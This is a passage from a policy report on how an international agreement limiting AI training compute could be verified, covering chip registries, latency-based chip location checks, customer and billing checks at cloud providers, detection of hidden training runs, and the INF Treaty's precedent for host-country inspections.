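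Licensing also gives some tenants a reason to hide, as export controls do for the owners of smuggled chips. A Chinese company that expects BIS to refuse its provider a licence may rent under another name. Under an agreement, tenants would answer more honestly if they could expect to keep using the clusters they declared.

The threshold is too high to enforce a strict training limit. Under the assumptions used earlier for smuggled chips, 758 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would ban, in about 15 days. They would need five months for 10^25 FLOP and over four years for 10^26. The rule would therefore cover any single cluster that could exceed a 10^26 limit within a few months, but a cluster below the threshold could still exceed MIRI's limit.

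A developer might also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers. If it could train across all ten sites, it would finish a 10^26 run in five months if it lost no efficiency, or in ten if it lost half its output. No single site would exceed the threshold. BIS might decide that the developer's software made the sites linked data centres, but a provider wouldn't realise that it needed a licence unless it knew about the other nine.

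China would get very little assurance from these rules. American companies do not have to tell BIS what they are training in Malaysia, and because they are excluded from the country requirement, they can build there more easily than their local competitors. US law also generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so Chinese inspectors could not examine the records. China has no comparable power over the supply of Nvidia chips that it could use to demand the same information about American users.

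The rules also do not apply to chips made without American technology. A Chinese manufacturer that made AI chips using only Chinese software and equipment could ship thousands of them to a data centre in Thailand without asking BIS for permission. Whether the rules cover many current Chinese chips is less clear, because their makers have relied on American tools. Even so, BIS has little practical influence when a Chinese factory supplies a Chinese-owned data centre and neither expects to buy from an American company again. A verifier would have to get the records of such a shipment from China or Thailand.

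## Can chips be traced and located wherever they are?

Inspectors could trace most new AI chips by counting them at the factories and recording every later owner. They could also check remotely that a cooperative owner's chips are roughly where they should be. Neither method would help much in finding the restricted chips already in China, because the sales records for those chips often end at a false buyer and their owners have no reason to turn on a tracking feature. Inspectors would have to search for the buildings that house the chips, which can work for large sites but rarely for small ones.

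### Counting chips from the factory

A chip registry tracks each chip by serial number from factory to destruction. The factory is the easiest place to start because few plants make cutting-edge AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20. An inspector would log each chip as it left the plant. The seller and the buyer would then both report every transfer, including the new owner and address, and the chip would stay in the registry until an inspector certified its destruction. Chinese plants would have to take part too, or the registry would miss Huawei's chips.

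Suppose factories have made a million chips of one model. Owners have declared 940,000, inspectors have certified the destruction of 10,000, and shipping records show 20,000 in transit or in warehouses. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. If each is as fast as an H100, the missing chips could perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about nine hours.

Some of the 30,000 might be clerical errors or unreported breakages, so the total would not show what had happened. But the registry also contains serial numbers, so investigators would have a list of the particular chips and the last recorded owner of each. If 25,000 of them had last belonged to the same three resellers, investigators would start with those resellers.

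Owners might also declare chips they no longer have, so inspectors would need to check a random sample. If a tenth of an owner's chips are missing, inspectors who check 29 have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Sixty-four H100s are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in six months. If an owner had removed that many from a site of 10,000, inspectors would have to check about 460 to have the same chance of detecting it.

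Some of this checking could happen without a visit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country. They expect little disruption, because data centres already replace broken chips. The rate was about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs, which would mean 45 replacements a year at a site with 10,000 chips. Another 29 requests would be tolerable there, but 460 would be a heavy burden. An agreement with China would need a neutral office in place of the embassy.

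Visits can reveal more if inspectors test the machines. When inspectors came to see the replica servers in the Supermicro case, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone who will meet the inspectors. They also suggest verifying a running chip's identity cryptographically instead of relying on its label.

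A registry would need the host country's government to make owners report and let inspectors in. BIS cannot do this alone. Its files show what exporters have shipped but generally not what is on a site now, and following a chip through foreign resellers requires access to foreign companies' records.

Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed to register them, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. A registry's first entries for these chips would have to come from sales records and owners' declarations, checked against customs data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates that kind of trade analysis as usable today and registries as feasible in the near term.

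### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification can test whether a chip is at its registered location. In the most promising version, a trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature identifies the chip, and because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. The server measures how long the exchange takes.

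Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 ms to go from a server to a chip and back, it spent at most 5 ms travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

A slow reply proves very little about a chip's location, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averages about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A delay of 356 ms would allow for a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a delay that long cannot rule out any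 location on Earth.

The next table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to prove it was not across a particular border, if the landmark server were right next to where the chip should be.

| Where the chip should be | Where it might be instead | Approximate distance | Longest round trip that rules this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Hainan, China | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Singapore | 300 km | 3 ms |
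| Western Taiwan | Mainland China | 130 km | 1.3 ms |
| Johor, on the strait | Singapore | 1 km | 0.01 ms |

Timing can therefore show quite easily that a chip in Johor is not in China, which matters most for export controls, but it cannot reliably show that the chip is in Johor rather than Singapore. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays a Tech Times report. If an agreement needed the finer distinction, for example because Malaysia had admitted inspectors and Singapore had not, someone would have to visit the registered address.

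Researchers can estimate a chip's location more precisely by learning how delay usually relates to distance in a region. A technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites a European study that used 80 landmark servers and had a median error under 100 km. These estimates assume the network is behaving normally, so an owner with unusually fast or slow lines could distort them. The safest calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. A 10 ms reply then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Based on experiments with real network data, IAPS expects that chips located where their owners say they are would often fail such a strict test, perhaps more than half the time.

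Timing requires less from the host country than a registry does. The chip's owner has to install the software and let the servers' messages through its firewall, but no inspector needs to enter the building, and a server in Singapore can time replies from a chip in Malaysia. The host government could still forbid owners from taking part.

Cost is not a serious obstacle. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put it higher, at up to $1 million for the chips' software plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even $12.5 million is half a percent of the cost of ByteDance's project in Malaysia.

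### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary form of location verification on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as reference points, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia has since developed optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which summarises Reuters.

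Nvidia offers tracking only as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest. As Nvidia describes it, the customer installs a small open-source program that sends data about temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud. The program can read data but cannot change the machine's settings. A daily check uses keys inside the chips to confirm that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. TechSpot reported that the service shows operators where their GPUs are, but Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the service confirms the location.

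The identity check works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so it excludes smuggled H100s and the H200s that Chinese companies can buy with a licence.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would be required to use it. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say which chips it meant. Even if all 100,000 were B200s, they would equal 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 1% of the 20 million that King counts as sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025.

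Any system of this kind is vulnerable if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then reply while the real chip is elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves in the hardware. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they update it varies from chip to chip. In a trial with 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they used the better match from two runs.

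However, each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem because the timing of the reply is supposed to reveal the chip's distance. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide about 2,900 km of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk. They also have not yet tested whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip is moved or its temperature changes.

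### Chips that do not reply

Timing works only when a chip is running and connected to a network. As Avellar and Grunewald note, it can't track a chip during shipping and storage, so it would not have detected the servers leaving Company-1 in unmarked boxes. It could have raised an alarm only later, when those servers failed to report from the data centre where they were supposed to be.

A chip that stops responding might be broken, in storage or part of a secret cluster. A registry could require each chip to reply on a schedule and send an inspector when one misses a reply. How often chips need to reply depends on the training limit. If 6,600 H100s went offline together, they could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP long before they missed a monthly reply. They would need nearly six months to exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so monthly replies would give inspectors plenty of warning.

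Scher and colleagues suggest combining the necessary update for existing chips with important security patches, so that owners will install it. That might persuade a university or a small company, but probably not the owner of a smuggled server. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that current chips could protect their keys from a determined government, and think more secure designs are at least two years away.

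### Searching for undeclared sites

An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a programme for finding undeclared chips. It starts with the largest clusters, which can break the training limit fastest and are the easiest to see. The table gives the target date for locating clusters of each size and Scher and colleagues' ratings of some methods that international inspectors could use. A dash means they do not count on the method at that size.

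| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for locating it | Satellite images | Electricity data | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | – | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | – | – | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | – | – | Very useful |

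These targets are too slow for many of the clusters they cover. Inspectors would have until day 100 to find a cluster of 900 H100-equivalents, which could break the limit in 13 days. They would have two years to find a cluster of just under 100 H100-equivalents, which could finish six forbidden runs in that time. The programme would still bring most of the world's chips under monitoring quickly, because most are in a small number of large facilities.

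Satellites can detect a large data centre by its substation, transmission lines and waste heat. An owner could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible from above. Since a secret data centre might be disguised as another heavy user of electricity, Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants.

Scher and Thiergart had been less optimistic about finding data centres from outside. There are tens of thousands in the world, few of them hold AI chips, and from a distance those chips are hard to distinguish from other computers. They thought a search might be effective if it only had to find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. If so, satellites would be unreliable even for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which 6,400 H100s can reach in six months. The two assessments are compatible if satellites mainly help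 inspectors choose which buildings to enter, since an image can show that a building uses a lot of power but not why.

Equipment suppliers can help inspectors find smaller clusters. Chip and server makers have sales records for recent years, which inspectors could sample instead of asking for every transaction. Data centres also depend on cooling technicians and other contractors, who may remember a site that is missing from the declaration. Scher and colleagues would also monitor the chip-repair trade, which seems sensible because owners of smuggled chips cannot send them back to Nvidia.

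*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues had in mind rules for thousands of chips running for months, which would involve a fairly large staff, but a few people could run a cluster of 64 chips.

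Chinese authorities could find small clusters much more easily than foreign inspectors. The authorities could offer to buy undeclared chips, give cheap electricity to owners who moved them to a monitored site, or pose as buyers to catch dealers. Scher and colleagues rate these methods very useful for domestic authorities looking for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. Foreign inspectors could not run sting operations in China without raising serious objections about sovereignty. The United States would therefore depend heavily on how hard Beijing searched for the smallest clusters.

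Anyone with a satellite can photograph a site without the host country's consent, but detailed electricity records usually have to come from a utility or a government, and confirming a suspicion requires permission to enter the site. Avellar and Grunewald recall that in Iraq in the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency now considers a much wider range of information about each country.

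### Is tracking a back door?

China's government sees the tracking of American chips as a possible security threat. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to answer questions about back doors, which are hidden ways to access or control a device. Transformer links China's concerns to the Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and that adding either would be a bad idea. It later said that its GPUs also had no hardware tracking technology, according to PC Guide.

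The same suspicion could cost Nvidia and its competitors sales. If foreign customers come to distrust American chips, some may buy from Huawei instead, and an American tracking system would not cover those chips. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked Congress to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements.

A timing check does not need a back door. The chip signs a number from the server and sends it back, and the server estimates the chip's location from the response time, without access to any models or data. The owner knows about the check and can stop it by disconnecting the chip, although an agreement would treat that as a reason to investigate.

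China has better grounds to worry about what location checks might lead to. IAPS itself suggests that regulators could eventually disable or slow down a chip that failed its check. Nvidia writes the firmware for its chips and has to obey American law, so Chinese officials may suspect that a future update would add this function. They can read the source code of Nvidia's monitoring program, but that does not reveal everything the firmware can do. The locations are also sensitive, because knowing where China's largest clusters are would help American military planners. American officials would surely have similar objections to a Chinese-designed device in their own data centres.

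The two governments could try to design the mechanism together. Baker and colleagues discuss separate monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, open hardware designs, and ways to check finished hardware against its published plans. For location checks, engineers from both countries could agree on a small device that signs messages and cannot switch off the chip beside it. Each government would pick some finished devices at random and take them apart before the rest went into use. If someone had altered 1% of a large batch, examining 300 devices would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. Both governments could run landmark servers, and some location methods still work when a minority of the servers report false times.

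Scher and Thiergart describe a similar device in a tamper-proof case that also encloses the AI chip. They estimate that it would take one to two years to develop, and perhaps another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Each side would still have to make sure that the other had not hidden a way to extract the keys. Someone would also need physical access to every chip, so the device could protect a cluster that inspectors had already found but would not help them find a secret one.

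A jointly designed device would address much of the concern about back doors, because Chinese engineers could check for themselves what it does. It would not make Beijing more willing to reveal where its chips are. An agreement that began before the devices were ready would have to rely on registries and visits. These avoid the problem of untrusted hardware, but the visits would put foreign inspectors inside Chinese data centres.

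China's objection is less of an obstacle in third countries. A Malaysian cloud company that owns its chips can install tracking software without Beijing's permission, even if its largest tenant is Chinese. The chips' replies would show that they were in or near Johor, but not who was renting them.

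## Could each government answer for its own companies abroad?

An agreement could cover many of the chips in third countries without requiring those countries to sign anything. China and the United States would each answer for their own companies, wherever those companies compute. Each government would declare the clusters its companies own or rent abroad and the large training runs they carry out there, and the other would compare that declaration with the cloud providers' records. This comparison is most reliable when the provider is independent of both the tenant and the tenant's government, and least reliable when a company runs its own data centre, as the big American cloud companies do.

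### The legal basis

Each government would require any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the country to report foreign clusters above a certain size. The report would give the site, the provider, the number and type of chips, the contract dates and the intended use. Large training runs abroad would need the same permission as runs at home. The rules would also cover subsidiaries and individual citizens, so that a citizen couldn't avoid them by doing the work through their own company in, for example, Singapore.

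International law lets a state regulate what its citizens and companies do abroad, but under the *Lotus* judgment of 1927 it may not use its powers on another state's territory without that state's permission. The US government can therefore order Oracle's American headquarters to hand over records about a cluster in Johor, but it cannot send officials into the data center without Malaysia's permission.

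The US and China have both joined two treaties that contain similar duties. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and supervise. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal ban on chemical weapons to its citizens anywhere in the world. An AI agreement would need an explicit clause of this kind, because a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do.

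Subsidiaries are harder to reach because they legally belong to the country where they are registered. A ByteDance subsidiary registered in Singapore is a Singaporean company, so China would have to act through the parent. US sanctions on Iran already work this way. Since 2012 they have barred foreign companies owned or controlled by Americans from most business there, and the penalty falls on the American parent. If a Chinese developer moved its headquarters and ownership to Singapore, China would no longer answer for it unless the agreement also covered companies run by Chinese citizens.

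Neither government yet requires the reports this design needs. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. China requires companies to register or seek approval for many investments abroad, and generally to notify the tax authorities of larger payments for foreign services. But a rental that an overseas subsidiary pays for with overseas revenue might not appear in either set of records. Beijing does influence its companies' choice of hardware. Tan notes that it has required technology companies to use more Chinese-made chips.

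China would expect the same duties to apply to American companies, and would be unlikely to agree to declare ByteDance's cluster if American companies could train nearby without declaring theirs. According to Tan, the largest American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. At the price per chip of ByteDance's Malaysian project, that would buy about 300,000 B200s. The real number is lower because some of the money pays for buildings and ordinary servers, but it could still be several times the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's project.

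### Comparing two sets of records

A cloud provider usually has to keep its customers' records confidential, so the two governments could require their companies to rent large clusters only under contracts that authorise the provider to give billing and usage records to the verifier. A Malaysian provider could then share the records without a new Malaysian law, unless an existing law forbade it.

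Suppose a Malaysian provider has 20,000 H100s in Johor and rents them to one Chinese and one American company. Each government would declare its own company's share of the chips, and the provider would release its contracts and invoices.

| Source | Chinese tenant | American tenant | Unrented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' declarations | 8,000 | 6,000 | – | 14,000 |
| Provider's contracts and invoices | 12,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

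The American figures match, but China's declaration is 4,000 chips short. In a 30-day month, the missing chips could supply 2.88 million chip-hours, or about 10^25 FLOP under the assumptions used earlier. That is enough for ten training runs at the level the MIRI draft would ban, or a tenth of a 10^26 FLOP run.

The electricity bill can show whether the 4,000 missing chips were working. The Supermicro servers imply 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so 18,000 busy chips would draw 22.5 megawatts and 14,000 would draw 17.5. If the meter averaged 22 megawatts, most of the missing chips were probably in use, even allowing for the power that idle servers draw.

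There could be an innocent explanation, such as that the Chinese company might have sublet the chips, another subsidiary might have declared them under its own name, or the contract might have started after the date of the declaration. Investigators could check each possibility against a document. If the documents supported none of them, Beijing would have to explain why one of its companies had paid for 12,000 chips and reported 8,000, and it would have to do so even if the company had deceived it.

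A gap in the other direction would also need explaining. If China declared 12,000 chips and the provider had billed for only 8,000, the other 4,000 might be at an undeclared site.

A dishonest provider could hide its tenant's use of the 4,000 chips by recording them as unrented. Both sets of records would then agree, and only the site's electricity use would be inconsistent with them. Checking electricity works for thousands of chips, but 64 H100s would use less than half a percent of this site's electricity, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation. An honest invoice would show 64 chips as clearly as 4,000, so under a strict training limit the check depends mostly on honest billing.

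The tenant's records can also expose a rental. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100s and H100s through Amazon's cloud. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, this came to light only because Reuters journalists read through Chinese procurement documents.

### Who is the customer?

None of this works if the provider does not know that its tenant is Chinese or American. Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long used against money laundering, are meant to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. These checks suit renting out computing power better than selling chips. A chip seller has no direct control over where the chip goes after the first sale, while a cloud provider can keep checking its customer and cut off access, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*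 points out.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require such checks, which Microsoft had already suggested. A draft US rule of January 2024 would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers' training runs of certain large models. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would have included the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. The draft rule carried out parts of the same Biden order that Trump later revoked. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that American cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or tell the government about them. The November rule changed this only indirectly.

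A shell company can pass a simple identity check, because its registration is genuine and its director is a real person. Hiding who is paying for a large cluster is harder. At the price Tencent is paying in Japan, 4,000 B200s would cost $320 million, and a new company with no products would need a backer to raise that much. A provider that asked where the money came from would have a good chance of discovering the backer, or at least of noticing that the answer made no sense. Tan suggests requiring an audit whenever a renter passes a certain amount of compute.

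Small rentals are much easier to disguise. Renting the 64 H100s that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 180 days would cost about $550,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and plenty of ordinary start-ups spend that much. Checks on customers would therefore be far more useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP than one of 10^24.

The agreement could make the checks simpler. Each government could give every declared cluster a reference number, and the provider would ask for that number before switching on the servers. A Chinese company using a shell company would then have to pretend to be from a third country, so providers could examine large third-country customers more closely.

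### Adding up split rentals

Banks also watch for structuring, in which a customer breaks a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. A developer can do the same with compute. It might train a model for a month with one provider and then continue with a second, or use several at once. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) warns that training methods that need less communication increase this risk.

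*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes an aggregate threshold. Providers would report large jobs to a central body, using a code instead of the customer's name. The body would add together a customer's jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, providers would report jobs starting at 10^24. A developer that bought 4 × 10^25 FLOP from each of three providers would stay under the limit with each one, but the central body would count a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

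Seferis and Fist would also flag a customer whose combined jobs ran fast enough to finish training a forbidden model within about three years. They reason that a developer forced to go slower would fall too far behind to matter. That speed is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and about 11 H100s, or between one and two ordinary servers, for the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

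A strict limit would also produce a huge number of reports. If providers again started flagging at a hundredth of the limit, they would report every job above 10^22 FLOP, which costs roughly $5,600 at $2 per chip-hour. Many university groups spend that much. There would also be more than a handful of providers to deal with. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host frontier training, but even INF Tech's modest cluster in Indonesia could reach 10^24 FLOP within days.

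The bigger weakness is that the calculation starts from the customer's identity, so one buyer using ten shell companies would have ten codes and ten small totals. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that a provider's separate customers may all be working for one actor. The central body could therefore treat all customers whose owners it cannot confirm as a single customer. If their combined total passed the threshold, providers would have to identify some of them or stop renting to them. This would be hard on honest start-ups with complicated ownership, so the body might apply it only to rentals of more than a few dozen chips.

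Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if a developer could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the simultaneous jobs would exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. For a customer with a confirmed identity, the central body could avoid this problem by counting every large job, whether or not the jobs exchanged data, but this would cause more false alarms.

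### What a provider can see

Providers already collect much of the information that the comparison needs. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal that Seferis and Fist build on, describes how non-confidential data can reveal a job's type and the amount of compute it uses. The customer must say how many servers it wants and for how long. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by that time gives the most compute the job could have used. Providers also monitor electricity use, the traffic between servers and the data going in and out. In a large training run, the servers constantly exchange data with each other but send little outside.

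Seferis and Fist turn this into a simple test with thresholds for total compute, speed and the bandwidth between servers. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two as potential training, and a job below all three as something else. A tenant can add fake activity to disguise a training run, but cannot remove the computing that the run needs. The test would probably also flag many large inference clusters, and their tenants would have to answer questions about them.

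More detailed readings can separate training from inference fairly well. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of the other work for training. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. The largest machines in the study had eight GPUs, so the results may not hold for clusters of thousands.

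Electrical signals alone are less conclusive. The method in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recognised undisguised training 94% to 100% of the time from signals that leak from the power supply. However, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a test in which all five jobs that merely had a similar rhythm of power use to training scored as training. One of them was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. A suspicious power reading is therefore a good reason to question a tenant, but it doesn't prove a violation.

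Confidentiality limits what else a provider could report. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides data even from the provider while a program runs. Lu thinks US law probably allows the government to require routine usage figures, such as the processing power used and the length of a run. Forcing a provider to decrypt data might be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to build a way to access the data might violate its freedom of speech. American companies could raise these arguments in court if an agreement required the US government to collect more than usage figures.

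A provider could therefore report that a job used up to 10^25 FLOP and looked like training, but often could not say which model the tenant was training. The hardware engineering firm amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that would rerun computations to check a developer's claims about them. The pilot is meant to confirm a few specific claims without revealing anything else, including the model and the customer's data. Such a system needs equipment inside the data centre, so it is more demanding for providers than sharing invoices.

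The November export rule may make the existing records easier to use. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. A cluster with its own hall and electricity meter would be much easier to check against a declaration than a few racks among many.

### When a government wants to cheat

A government that intends to cheat will leave the company doing its secret training off the list. But it has less power to hide a training run abroad than one at home. In China, Beijing has authority over the data centre, the electricity company and the tax office. For a run in Johor, the contract, invoices and meter readings may all be held by companies that Beijing cannot order to alter them. How much protection this gives depends on who the provider is.

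| Tenant | Provider | Who could expose an omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | American company | The provider, on orders from Washington |
| Chinese company | Malaysian or Japanese company | The provider, if its contract and local law allow |
| Chinese company | Chinese-owned company | The landlord, the electricity company or staff |
| American company | Itself | The landlord, the electricity company or staff |

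The ByteDance cluster that Oracle runs in Malaysia is the easiest for the United States to check, because Oracle has to obey American law. Aolani, ByteDance's Malaysian provider, is outside Beijing's control but may not be impartial. ByteDance accounts for most of Aolani's planned business, so Aolani would have a strong reason to keep quiet about an omission. A provider like that would need something to lose from a false report, such as its supply of new chips.

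A cheating government would also learn which providers to avoid. Once the agreement was in force, Beijing could tell a company to do its secret training with a Chinese-owned provider. The parties could ban large rentals from providers with ties to the tenant's own country. But Washington would find it hard to accept the same rule, since it would stop Microsoft or Google from using their own data centres.

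China would therefore get less from this design than the United States. When an American cloud company trains a model on its own servers, the contract, invoices and usage data belong to the company under suspicion. The chips' own readings are also less trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari note that an operator, unlike a tenant, controls all the software, so their method would need tamper-resistant hardware to work against an operator.

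China would still have some outside evidence. Most data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia is in rented buildings, so a separate landlord often knows how much electricity a tenant uses, and the two largest landlords have ties to China. Local technicians might also talk, because they have no particular loyalty to either government. China could use this evidence to detect an undeclared American cluster, but would learn little from it about what the cluster was doing.

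Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view of how much one state can learn without another's cooperation in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published at Oxford in July 2025. A state can see the broad pattern of the other's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably find out what the chips are computing. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to train across many small sites with little loss, so checks would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. On that assumption, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would put special monitoring hardware in the data centres and analyse the results in a jointly checked facility. Comparing declarations with invoices could start much sooner. To learn what an American company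 was training on its own servers in Johor, though, China would need access to the site, which both the company and Malaysia would have to agree to.

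## Would host countries admit inspectors?

Host governments would probably admit inspectors to a short list of large data centres if Washington and Beijing asked together, though most would want something in return. In 1987 and 1988, seven European countries similarly agreed to let American or Soviet inspectors visit missile sites on their territory. Inspecting data centres would be harder because they are private businesses that the hosts want to keep, and because nobody can tell what a chip has been computing by looking at it.

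### How Europe's missile hosts gave consent

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. Many of the missiles were in other countries. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, the Americans insisted on a treaty with only two parties. It therefore could not oblige the host countries to admit inspectors, so the two powers needed the hosts' separate consent, which they obtained in two steps.

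Each power first made an agreement with its own allies. The United States negotiated with Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain during the treaty talks, and the six countries signed in Brussels on 11 December. The Soviet Union signed with East Germany and Czechoslovakia in East Berlin on the same day.

Each host then exchanged diplomatic notes with the rival power that would send inspectors. In these notes, the host confirmed that it would allow inspections, and the inspecting power promised to respect the host's laws. The United States exchanged notes with East Germany on 23 December and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

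Under the Brussels text, which the US Department of Defense publishes as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, the hosts accepted only those treaty duties they expressly agreed to. The United States remained fully responsible to the Soviet Union for American facilities on their territory, so if Soviet inspectors found a problem at the Florennes missile base, Moscow would complain to Washington. Belgium's government explained why this suited it in a bill of June 1988, the Kamer van Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Wetsontwerp houdende goedkeuring van volgende Internationale Akten* (1988). It argued that Belgium, as an interested third party, should make the inspections possible but had nothing to gain from being drawn into disputes between the superpowers.

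The hosts also kept some control over inspections. They could reject an inspector who had a criminal record there or whom they had once expelled. They could join the Americans in examining the team's equipment and could nominate some of the escorts. The United States needed their agreement before accepting any change to the inspection rules that affected them.

East Germany and Czechoslovakia obtained much the same terms from the Soviet Union, according to the *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989), as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR. The Soviet Union had to act on either host's request for protection if that host thought the inspections endangered its interests. The western agreement ran for 13 years and the eastern one for as long as inspections continued, according to the gazette.

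East Germany was a secretive state, and its leader, Erich Honecker, admitted that years of American inspection rights would bring complicated new tasks, but he had his own reasons to agree. According to Wentker's *The German Democratic Republic, Gorbachev, and the INF Treaty*, Honecker wanted the Soviet missiles off East German soil and wanted to show Mikhail Gorbachev, whose domestic reforms he rejected, that East Germany was a valuable ally on disarmament. The signing in East Berlin also gave him a good deal of prestige.

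### What the missile inspectors could see

For a short-notice inspection in Belgium, the Soviet side had to tell Washington at least 16 hours before landing in Brussels when its team would arrive and who was on it, and Washington had to tell the Belgians immediately. The team named the site it wanted to see between 4 and 24 hours after the scheduled arrival. Its hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, and starting one hour after the site was named, nobody could remove a missile or launcher from it. The team of up to ten people could spend 24 hours inside, or 32 if the escorts agreed.

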